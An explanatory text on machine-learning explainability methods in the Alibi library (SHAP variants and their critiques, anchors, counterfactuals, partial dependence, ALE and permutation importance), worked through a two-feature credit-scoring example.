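Alibi adds support for spreading a batch of KernelSHAP explanations over several processes, according to Seldon's *Algorithm Overview*. KernelSHAP needs only a model's predictions, so a team with a PyTorch network can use it through Alibi.

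### When features are correlated

People who miss payments often have high debt as well. In the extreme case, half of all applicants have both problems and the other half have neither. The average risk is then 0.45, which leaves 0.35 of the refused applicant's 0.80 risk to explain.

KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP fill in absent features without regard to the known ones. They combine the applicant's missed payments with every debt value in the background data, half of them low, and get an average risk of 0.55. Keeping the applicant's high debt and varying missed payments instead gives 0.50. The resulting attributions are 0.20 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. But the calculation uses the model's outputs for people with only one of these problems, and no such applicants exist.

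The *conditional* approach instead averages only over applicants who match what is known. Everyone with missed payments has high debt, and vice versa, so the risk rises to 0.80 as soon as either fact is known. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.35 and the other gets nothing, so each gets 0.175 when averaged over both orders.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives different attributions again. Suppose the two problems occurred together in all but a few of the training examples. If the tree tests missed payments first, the attributions are about 0.325 for missed payments and 0.025 for debt. If it tests debt first, they are about 0.05 for missed payments and 0.30 for debt. Both trees return the same risk for every possible applicant, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the tests. A lender with strongly correlated features should be wary of this version, even though it is fast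 and needs no background data.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to use the interventional or the conditional approach. A second credit model illustrates the disagreement. It ignores missed payments and returns a risk of 0.80 for high debt and 0.10 otherwise. If high debt and missed payments always occur together, it gives every real applicant the same risk as the original model.

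| | Interventional: missed payments | Interventional: debt | Conditional: missed payments | Conditional: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Debt-only model | 0 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The interventional figures correctly show that the second model ignores missed payments, but they depend on queries about people who do not exist. The conditional figures use only realistic applicants but cannot distinguish the two models. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-feature case to argue that conditioning can mislead by crediting a feature the model never uses.

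Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but assumed that features were independent to make the calculation practical, so KernelSHAP computes interventional values. Both later worked with Chen, Janizek and colleagues on *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that neither approach is right in general. It describes interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for models that use few features and conditional values where inputs are highly correlated.

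Kumar and colleagues accept neither as a general solution. They point out that the interventional approach tests a model on feature combinations absent from its training data. The model has learned little about these, so its outputs there are a poor guide to how it treats real cases. Those outputs can also be manipulated. They cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

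Their objections to the conditional approach are partly practical. It requires estimating how the features are distributed for every possible set of known features, and it relies on relations between features that the model may never have learned. The results also depend on which columns count as features. Suppose again that the two problems are unrelated, but the lender's table lists high debt twice under different names. The refused applicant's conditional value for missed payments rises from 0.25 to about 0.27, while the value for debt falls from 0.20 to about 0.09 for each column. The predictions are the same, but debt now looks much less important in a ranked list, and even the two columns together total only 0.18. Chen and Storchan (2021), who worked at JPMorgan, raise the same problem in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*.

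One proposed remedy is to use knowledge of causes. If high debt causes people to miss payments, the explainer can consider only orderings in which debt comes before missed payments. Debt then gets the whole 0.35 when the two always occur together. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the attributions depend heavily on how much the user knows, or assumes, about cause and effect.

The choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the explanation is for. A refusal notice under Regulation B must give factors that the lender scored. Interventional values are safer for this, because conditional values could name a column that the model ignores. In a discrimination audit, conditional values can be more useful. If a model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses postcode in its place, they can reveal the link, provided that the auditor includes the characteristic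 in the calculation. In both cases, an auditor should compare the two sets of values, because a large difference means that the features are too closely related for a single list to be reliable.

Correlation between features also limits what attributions reveal about the world. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to recognise people who had had a heart attack, using ten features and 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank health study. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third for one model, seventh for another and last for the other two. Salih and colleagues treat this as a weakness of SHAP. The rankings may instead be accurate accounts of four models that rely on different features from a correlated group, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about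 what causes heart attacks.

### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Some objections apply even when features are unrelated. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where each feature averages zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. The paper also shows that a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, though a person might reasonably read it that way. If the score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages zero, someone with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2 for x but already has the highest possible score, so any change to x would lower it.

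Huang and Marques-Silva make a more radical objection. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters for a prediction and a non-zero value to one that does not. Sampling error and correlation play no part in this. A small example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*:

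| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all four rows are equally common, the Shapley values for the input in the bottom row are zero for the first feature and 0.25 for the second, even though the second looks irrelevant to this prediction because the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only the first feature is known and to 1.25 if only the second is known. Adding the first feature therefore raises the average by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, and these two effects cancel out. The second feature accounts for the remaining 0.25 between the average output and the prediction.

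*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the critics' result to models whose outputs vary continuously. The critics have also narrowed their view of the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the choice of v, the average output, and set out to replace it.

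The arithmetic in these examples is not disputed, but the critics' definition of "importance" is. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. Shapley values measure how the average output changes as features become known, and the second feature in the table above does change it. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, because each follows from different assumptions. That is a fair reply to the claim that SHAP is broken, but it does not help the many users who read a zero as "the model did not rely on this", a reading that the counterexample proves can be wrong.

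Some researchers acknowledge SHAP's limitations but defend it by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", its use in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), who quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, answer that popularity does not establish rigour, which is true of the citation count at least. There is some direct evidence that people find SHAP values natural. Lundberg and Lee gave online participants simple stories, such as one about three men who earned money according to their best score, and asked them to divide the credit. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or another method, DeepLIFT. But the two tests had only 30 and 52 participants, who already understood the models, unlike most people who need an explanation.

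### Corrected scores

The critics' replacement keeps Shapley's formula but changes v, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, only the two problems together guarantee refusal, so each feature gets 0.50. This version doesn't require choosing background data.

For an accepted applicant with high debt and a clean payment record, the corrected scores are 1 for the record and 0 for debt, because a clean record guarantees acceptance whatever the debt. If the four groups are equally common, the ordinary Shapley values are −0.25 for the record and +0.10 for debt. The corrected scores describe the lender's decision, which did not depend on debt. The ordinary values describe the risk estimate, and a risk analyst would want to know that debt raised it by 0.10, though an applicant may care more about the decision. Corrected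 scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk estimate.

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for them too, because a guarantee over all possible inputs can fail on a single applicant who could never exist. For complex models, the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. If the sample contained only applicants with both problems or neither, nuSHAP would wrongly report that missed payments alone guarantee refusal by the credit model.

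In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. The overlap between them, measured from 0 to 1 with a focus on the top five features, averaged 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features and 0.70 on a logic puzzle with six, but 0.05 on a dataset with 85 features and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two rankings, which fits the larger datasets better than the small ones. The low scores show that the choice of v matters a great deal in practice, but they don't show that SHAP is wrong unless one already accepts the critics' definition of importance.

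A lighter correction, sSHAP, runs the ordinary SHAP package on a modified model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees from their earlier critique. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. But they chose trees on which SHAP was known to fail, and they acknowledge that sSHAP has no general guarantee. Because sSHAP is an addition to the SHAP package and nuSHAP is a separate prototype, a team that uses SHAP through Alibi gets the ordinary SHAP scores.

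## Rules and counterfactuals for single predictions

The corrected scores in the previous section depend on which features guarantee a prediction. An anchor states such a set of features as a rule, but tolerates a small share of exceptions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had also developed LIME, proposed the method in *Anchors* (2018) because a LIME explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to. In a film review, "not" counts as positive in "not bad" and negative in "not good", and a reader who sees only one of these explanations may apply it to the wrong sentence. The anchor "not" and "bad" applies only to reviews that contain both words.

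### Precision and coverage

A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies A and:

P[ f(z) = f(x) ] ≥ τ, for inputs z drawn at random from those that satisfy A

Here f is the model's decision and τ is the required precision, usually 0.95. Many rules may pass this test, so the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of all inputs that satisfy it. If the four groups in the credit model are equally common, the candidate rules for the refused applicant are:

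| Rule | Share refused (precision) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Missed payments | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Only the last rule is an anchor, so neither problem alone is enough for a refusal. The applicant's SHAP values of 0.25 and 0.20 do not show this.

### How the search works

As with Shapley values, there are usually too many combinations of features to check them all, and estimating the precision of each rule takes many predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build rules up one condition at a time, using a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising candidates in each round:

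1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more of the input's feature values.
3. Estimate the precision of the new rules by sampling, and keep the best few.
4. If a kept rule passes the precision test and has greater coverage than any earlier anchor, record it.
5. Repeat until no remaining rule could beat the recorded anchor's coverage. Extra conditions can only lower coverage, so the search can drop many rules early.

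Step 3 uses most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each rule is a machine, and each play draws an input that satisfies the rule and checks whether the model gives it the original prediction. The KL-LUCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. It repeatedly samples from the rule with the highest estimated precision and from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance.

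The algorithm therefore needs few predictions to reject clearly bad rules. The tolerance matters when rules are equally good. In the credit model, "missed payments" and "high debt" both have a precision of exactly 0.50, so without a tolerance the algorithm could keep sampling indefinitely. With one, it picks either rule, and the next round adds the other condition. It then samples from the combined rule until there is enough evidence that the precision is above or below τ.

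Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten rules per round, with a tolerance of 0.1 and an allowed error probability of 0.05. Seldon's *alibi.explainers package* defaults to one rule per round, a tolerance of 0.15 and an error probability of 0.1. Keeping one rule is faster, but the search cannot recover from a poor early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced beam search to address this, so a team that wants the published method has to raise the beam size, which is the number of rules kept per round.

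Text explanations depart further from the definition. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation. Alibi's text explainer also stops by default at the first rule that passes, while its tabular explainer keeps searching.

Generating each explanation in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes to save time by reusing rules found for earlier inputs.

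### Long, empty and failed anchors

An anchor must fix enough features to stop the prediction from changing. Far from the decision boundary, one or two features may be enough. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan, but for middling scores the anchor also needed the loan amount. Near the boundary, almost any change can alter the prediction, so the anchor has to fix almost every feature. One person in a census dataset had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, country and occupation. Such a rule applies to very few other people. Its length is a useful warning that the decision was close, but a LIME explanation may give more insight here.

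An anchor can also be empty, in which case it gives an applicant no reason for the decision. If the lender refuses only 4% of applicants, the rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.96 for every accepted applicant, which meets the usual threshold. Alibi's *Anchors* page warns that this is typical of very imbalanced data.

Sometimes no rule reaches the required precision. Alibi sorts numerical features into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data, and each condition can only specify a bin. If a model refuses applicants with debts above £12,000 and one bin runs from £10,000 to £20,000, no rule on debt can separate refusals from approvals within that bin. When no rule is precise enough, the explainer still returns the best one it found, so software should check the reported precision before displaying an anchor to users.

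### Dependence on the sampling distribution

Precision depends on how the explainer fills in the features that the rule leaves free. In the extreme case from the previous section, half of all applicants have both missed payments and high debt, and half have neither. If the explainer draws real applicants with missed payments, all of them have high debt, and the rule "missed payments" alone has a precision of 1.0. If it combines missed payments with debt values from random applicants, half of the resulting cases have low debt and the precision is 0.50. This is again the choice between conditional and interventional values, and an anchor doesn't show which one the software used.

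For text, Alibi can replace the words outside the anchor with a placeholder, similar words or words that a language model suggests, and the choice can change the anchor. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept part of a photograph of a beagle and laid other pictures over the rest. The network still recognised a beagle when the dog appeared under water or with a human body. These results mostly show how the network handles collages that it will never receive in use.

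### Whether people can use anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's output for new inputs, with "I don't know" as an option. After one explanation on the census data, 100% of their predictions were right with an anchor and 68% with LIME. But they made predictions for only 43% of inputs with an anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly more accurate on that dataset, at 90% to 87%. Anchors led clearly in the other comparable tests, except for one near tie. Anchors seem to make people more careful about where an explanation applies. The study did not test whether anchors lead to better decisions, and its participants knew far more about models than most loan applicants do.

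### Wachter's counterfactuals

An anchor identifies what keeps a decision the same, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would reverse it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for the changed input x′ that minimises:

λ × ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f is the model's numerical output, y′ is the target output, and d measures the distance from the original input x. The weight λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to x. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

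The smooth version of the credit model from the previous section, 0.10 + 0.20m + 0.10d + 0.40md, shows the effect. The target risk here is 0.45, just below the cut-off, and distance is the total change in the two features. With λ at 2, the best option is to leave the refused application unchanged. With λ at 10, the best change lowers the risk to 0.53, which is still too high. With λ at 100, it lowers the risk to 0.46, which is low enough, but the resulting applicant has about 0.43 of a record of missed payments, which is meaningless.

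Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. Their search proposed values such as 0.3 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. They fixed it by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closest result. For the refused applicant, the same fix gives two sensible answers: no missed payments, or no high debt.

The choice of distance matters just as much. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 2.7 raised it to 8.4, because grades cover a much smaller numerical range than exam scores and changing them added little to the distance. After Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its spread, the proposed average was 2.9, with most of the change in the exam score. They recommend dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that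 extreme values barely affect, and adding up the results. This distance also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

For black students, the counterfactual search changed race to white in every case, which showed that race affected the model's predictions. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race had no effect.

### Pertinent positives and negatives

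Alibi also offers the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which explains a prediction by what is present in the input and what is absent. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same prediction. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that would change the prediction, so its absence is part of the explanation. In the paper's medical example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which could indicate flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and phlegm points to flu, so those two symptoms are pertinent negatives.

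For a change δ to the input x, the search for a pertinent negative minimises:

c × (prediction loss) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The prediction loss is low when the class has changed, and the next two terms keep the change small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct typical inputs. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises unrealistic results. The search for a pertinent positive is similar, but the prediction loss is low when the class stays the same, and the penalties apply to the part of the input that remains.

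*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual, but this does not quite hold for the original method, CEM, which only allows additions. In the credit model, if "absent" means having no problem, high debt is a pertinent negative for an accepted applicant with missed payments. The refused applicant already has both problems, so there is nothing to add and no pertinent negative, although two counterfactuals exist. CEM suits images, where a black pixel is plainly blank, better than tables with columns such as age, which has no obvious blank value.

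### Prototypes

The autoencoder term checks whether a result resembles the data in general, not whether it resembles the class it is supposed to join. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a model that predicts house prices. Adding bedrooms to the input might raise the predicted price above £500,000, but a small house with many bedrooms doesn't resemble other houses in that price range.

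Their method adds a term that pulls the search towards a *prototype*, a typical example of another class. If an encoder (the half of an autoencoder that compresses the input) is available, the prototype is the average encoding of the nearest examples that the model puts in that class. Otherwise, it is a nearby training example from the class, which the software finds using a search structure called a k-d tree.

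The pull toward a prototype also saves time. If the explainer can only query the model, it has to estimate the gradient by nudging each feature up and down, which takes 1,568 predictions per step for a 28 × 28 image. The prototype lets the search drop the prediction loss and make one query per step to check whether the class has changed. Even with direct access to gradients, average search time fell from 13.1 seconds to 1.9 on images of handwritten digits and from 2.7 to 0.2 on a breast cancer dataset.

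Van Looveren and Klaise also report more realistic counterfactuals on both datasets. They measure this by comparing how well two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the original class, reconstruct the counterfactual. The check is reasonable, but no people judged the results, and the breast cancer test used only 19 cases. Using prototypes also tends to change more features. This seems right for the cancer data, because the average and the largest cell radius should move together, but it makes the advice longer.

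### A generator trained by reinforcement learning

All these methods run a new search for every input. According to Seldon, Alibi's versions also assume a differentiable model, so they are a poor fit for decision trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes a method that avoids both problems by training a neural network to produce counterfactuals directly.

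During training, the generator receives an encoded input, the model's current prediction, a target prediction and limits on how each feature may change. It outputs a new encoding, which a decoder turns back into a table row. The software enforces the limits on this row and sends it to the model. For a classifier, the reward is 1 if the model returns the target and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this reward, and its gradients are used in place of the model's. Further loss terms keep the changes small and the results realistic. After training, the generator can produce counterfactuals for a whole batch of inputs in one pass.

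Samoilescu and colleagues compared their method with others, including DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) and a lookup of the nearest training example in the target class. For five kinds of model on each of five datasets, they measured *validity*, the percentage of results that the model assigned to the target class.

| Dataset | Alibi's generator | DiCE, random search | DiCE, genetic search | Nearest training example |
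|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 98.6 | 99.9 | 33.9 | 91.0 |
| Breast cancer | 99.2 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 86.8 | 92.7 | 72.1 | 100.0 |
| Portuguese bank | 98.3 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Spambase (email) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 40.9 | 100.0 |

DiCE's random search had slightly higher validity than the generator on every dataset, but the generator was faster and made smaller changes to numerical features. It produced up to 1,000 counterfactuals "within a few seconds", while the other methods were allowed up to 10 seconds for each one. On Adult, DiCE's random search changed numerical features about nine times as much as the generator did, though it changed fewer categorical ones.

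The timing excludes training. Samoilescu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 128, so if each step uses a new batch, the model has to evaluate about 12.8 million proposed inputs before the first explanation. A lender would need to repeat the training when it replaced the model, because the generator learned from the old model's outputs. The method makes sense for a service that explains many decisions by a stable model, but a direct search or a lookup is simpler for a few refusals a day.

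### From a valid answer to usable advice

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives the changed input the desired output, and *actionable* if the person can make the change. Both of the refused applicant's counterfactuals are valid, but an applicant may be able to pay off a debt and cannot undo a payment missed last year. The missed-payment counterfactual is a poor guide to what to do next, but it does show that the payment record was decisive and worth checking for errors.

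The prototype method can hold chosen features at their original values, and the reinforcement-learning generator also accepts ranges, so that age can rise but not fall. The usefulness of these limits depends on the knowledge used to set them. In one example that Samoilescu and colleagues call actionable, a 40-year-old salesman with a high school education reaches the higher income class by earning a master's degree and moving into white-collar work, while his age stays at 40. The result satisfies every limit but doesn't account for the years and money the change would take, or for anything else in his record that might change in the meantime. If the limits rule out every valid answer, the lender should tell the applicant that no change within their control would have altered the decision.

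*Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training the model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible and respect limits on what people can change. Applying this to an existing model requires retraining it.

### Several equally near answers

The refused applicant's two counterfactuals each change one feature, so they are equally close. Software that returns only one may pick either, and the choice can depend on where the search randomly starts. Wachter and colleagues suggest running the search from several starting points and giving the person the different results, because one counterfactual may involve only facts the person cannot change.

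Restarting the search may keep producing the same counterfactual. DiCE instead looks for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the input but different from one another. It measures variety with a determinant, which for two counterfactuals with similarity s is 1 − s², or zero if they are identical. Alibi's generator gets variety by applying random limits to the features, which lowered validity from 98.6% to 97.5% on Adult and from 86.8% to 76.6% on Covertype. For the refused applicant, two answers are clearly better than one, but a list of ten would bring back the problem of choosing.

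### Counterfactuals that fail after retraining

Advice takes time to follow, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. In the earlier drift example, applicants with only missed payments started to default 60% of the time. A retrained model would refuse them, so an applicant who had spent a year paying off debts on the lender's advice would be refused again.

The problem arises even without drift, because equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, searched for the smallest changes that 12 neural networks would all accept, then tried those changes on 50 new networks with the same design. On six datasets, all 12 original networks often accepted the changes, but all 50 new ones did so in only 0–2% of cases. The nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary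 can make it fail.

Jabbari's own method, ORPM, limits the size of the change and looks for the change that does best with the least favourable model. In each round, it finds a good change for a weighted mix of models, then gives more weight to the models that scored that change worst. With the larger of two size limits, 92% of its changes on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, worked for all 12 known networks and 90% worked for all 50 new ones. On German credit data, the figures were 94% and 20%. In a test with linear models on another credit dataset, none of its changes worked for all 50 new models. A rival method, ElliCE, reached 99% there because it protects against a whole region of similar models, not only a list of known ones.

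Applicants also have to do more to follow robust advice. On the German data, with 24 linear models and a small budget for changes, 92.5% of applicant-and-model pairs had a successful change, but only 57.2% of applicants had one change that worked for every model. A larger budget closed most of this gap, but some applicants may not be able to make the more demanding changes.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other remedies, including methods that guarantee a given probability that advice will stay valid after a random retraining and methods that allow for a range of future data. None can cover every change a lender might make. A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by promising to honour its advice until a stated date, although it would then bear the risk that its old model was wrong.

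### What counterfactuals disclose

Every counterfactual reveals a point close to the model's decision boundary, which helps anyone trying to copy the model. With a linear model, the shortest line from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so one exact nearest counterfactual is enough to determine the whole boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) studies attacks on linear models. For more complex models, the review *SoK* (2026) describes an attack that reached about 93% fidelity on the Adult dataset with 1,000 queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that optimal counterfactuals also make it efficient to copy decision trees and tree ensembles.

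Explanations can also leak training data. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites research in which access to counterfactuals made it easier to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The nearest-example lookup in the table above is riskier because it returns a real record, which for a lender could belong to another customer.

One proposed defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) compares applying it to the model, the explainer or both. The noise can make predictions or explanations worse. *SoK* reports that several diverse counterfactuals, the remedy for equally near answers, help an attacker more than one does. A lender can reduce the risk more simply by giving counterfactuals only to people it has refused and limiting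 repeat applications, instead of offering counterfactuals through an open interface. A genuine applicant needs one or two answers, while the attack on Adult used 1,000 queries.

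## Effects across the whole model, similar training cases and trust scores

Anchors and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time, but a model auditor also needs explanations of the whole model. Alibi provides these as curves that plot the model's output against one feature and scores that rank features by importance.

### Partial dependence

*Partial dependence* is the average prediction if every case had the same value of one feature. For feature j and value x:

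PDⱼ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, rᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, and rᵢ stands for the other features of case i, which keep their real values. The software repeats the calculation for a range of values of x and joins the results into a curve.

Suppose again that half of the lender's applicants have both missed payments and high debt, and half have neither.

| Debt set to | Applicants with a clean record | Applicants with missed payments | Partial dependence |
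|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.30 (never occurs) | 0.20 |
| High | 0.20 (never occurs) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The curve for debt rises from 0.20 to 0.50, but half of the combinations used to compute it never occur. Averaging also hides the difference between the two groups, which *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves show by plotting each applicant separately. Alibi added both kinds of curve in version 0.8.0, along with a faster method for some tree models, according to Seldon's *Alibi Explain v0.8.0*.

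Alibi can also turn a partial dependence curve into an importance score by measuring how much the curve varies. This score can be badly wrong when features interact. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, each of which averages zero. Both partial dependence curves are flat, so both features would score zero even though they are the only features the model uses.

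### Accumulated local effects

The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, by Christoph Molnar, illustrates the problem of impossible cases with house prices. To find the average price at 30 m², partial dependence sets the area of every house to 30 m², even those with ten rooms. Averaging only the real houses of about 30 m² avoids this but mixes the effect of area with that of room count, because small houses also have fewer rooms. In the credit example, averaging real applicants would give 0.10 for low debt and 0.80 for high debt, which attributes the effect of both problems to debt alone.

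*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) average differences between predictions instead. For houses of about 30 m², the software compares the prediction at 31 m² with the prediction at 29 m² and leaves the number of rooms alone. Whatever the rooms add to the price by themselves is in both predictions and cancels out. The software does this in each narrow bin of the feature's range and adds up the results:

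ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) ] − c

The inner sum runs over the nₖ cases in bin k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The outer sum runs over all bins up to the one that contains x, and the constant c sets the curve's average to zero. The curve shows how predictions change as the feature rises, for cases whose actual feature values are close to each point.

Apley tested partial dependence and ALE on 200 points with two nearly equal features and a true outcome of x₁ + x₂². A decision tree predicted poorly in the regions without data, which distorted its partial dependence curves, while its ALE curves stayed close to the true effects. The same happened with many of 50 neural networks trained on fresh data. ALE also needs only two predictions per case, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve, so a 50-point partial dependence curve takes 25 times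 as many predictions.

ALE does not help with the two yes/no features in the credit example. Debt has only one step, from low to high, so every applicant falls into the same bin. The software averages the changes of 0.10 and 0.50 and gets a rise of 0.30. Partial dependence gives the same result and uses the same impossible applicants. If debt were an amount in pounds that tended to be larger for people with missed payments, the software could compare small changes around real cases. When two features always change together, the data contain no one with only one of the problems, so no method can recover their separate effects.

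Alibi's version has other limits:

- It computes curves only for single features, and Apley warns against reading these alone when features interact strongly. Alibi users can plot partial dependence for a pair of features instead.
- A feature such as occupation has no natural order, so it has no neighbouring values to compare. Seldon's *ALE* page warns that results for such features would be misleading.
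- By default, a bin can contain as few as four cases, so a jagged curve may be mostly noise. Larger bins are steadier but average over a wider range.

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these curves from training data or held-out data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that the bias from using training data was negligible. The number of cases mattered more, especially for ALE, so the larger dataset is usually better. Molnar reports that ALE and partial dependence often look similar even when features are correlated. He advises drawing both and, if they agree, using partial dependence because it is easier to interpret.

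### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The software shuffles that feature's column, so that each case gets another case's value, and records how much the average error grows:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(x′ᵢ)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the true outcome, x′ᵢ is case i after the shuffle, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. Unlike the two kinds of curve, this calculation needs labels, which the lender has only for accepted applicants.

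Suppose the lender knows every outcome, the model's risk figures are right, and applicants still have either both problems or neither. Shuffling debt changes a quarter of the predictions from 0.80 to 0.30 and another quarter from 0.10 to 0.20, which raises the average squared error by 0.065. Shuffling missed payments raises it by 0.10. Both increases come entirely from predictions for shuffled records with only one of the two problems, which match no real applicant.

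Hooker and Mentch (2019) showed in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that permutation importance can rank features in the wrong order. They generated data from a formula with ten features of known weight, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models ranked them correctly. Permuting a correlated feature produced combinations far from the training data, and the flexible models' errors on those combinations inflated the pair's importance scores.

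Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or shuffling it only among cases with similar values of the other features. In the credit example, everyone with missed payments has high debt, so the restricted shuffle would change nothing and both features would score zero. These scores are correct in the sense that each feature is redundant given the other, but an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores both. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider such underestimates as serious as the original problem and propose a score built from local effects.

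Restricted methods can also disagree with one another. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. The plain shuffle gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220. One restricted method reduced this to 0.72 and another to 54. Plain shuffling affected a random forest on the same data much less, so the distortion depends on how a model behaves outside its training data.

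Alibi uses the plain shuffle. For features that always occur together, an auditor could shuffle both columns as a pair, which creates no impossible applicants. In the credit example, shuffling the pair raises the error by 0.245, but this figure does not show how much each feature contributes.

### Similar training cases

Another way to explain a prediction is to show training cases that the model treats similarly. Alibi's *similarity explainer* does this for neural networks in TensorFlow or PyTorch. It is a white-box method that compares gradients, which measure how the model's error on a case responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Integrated Gradients instead uses gradients with respect to the input.

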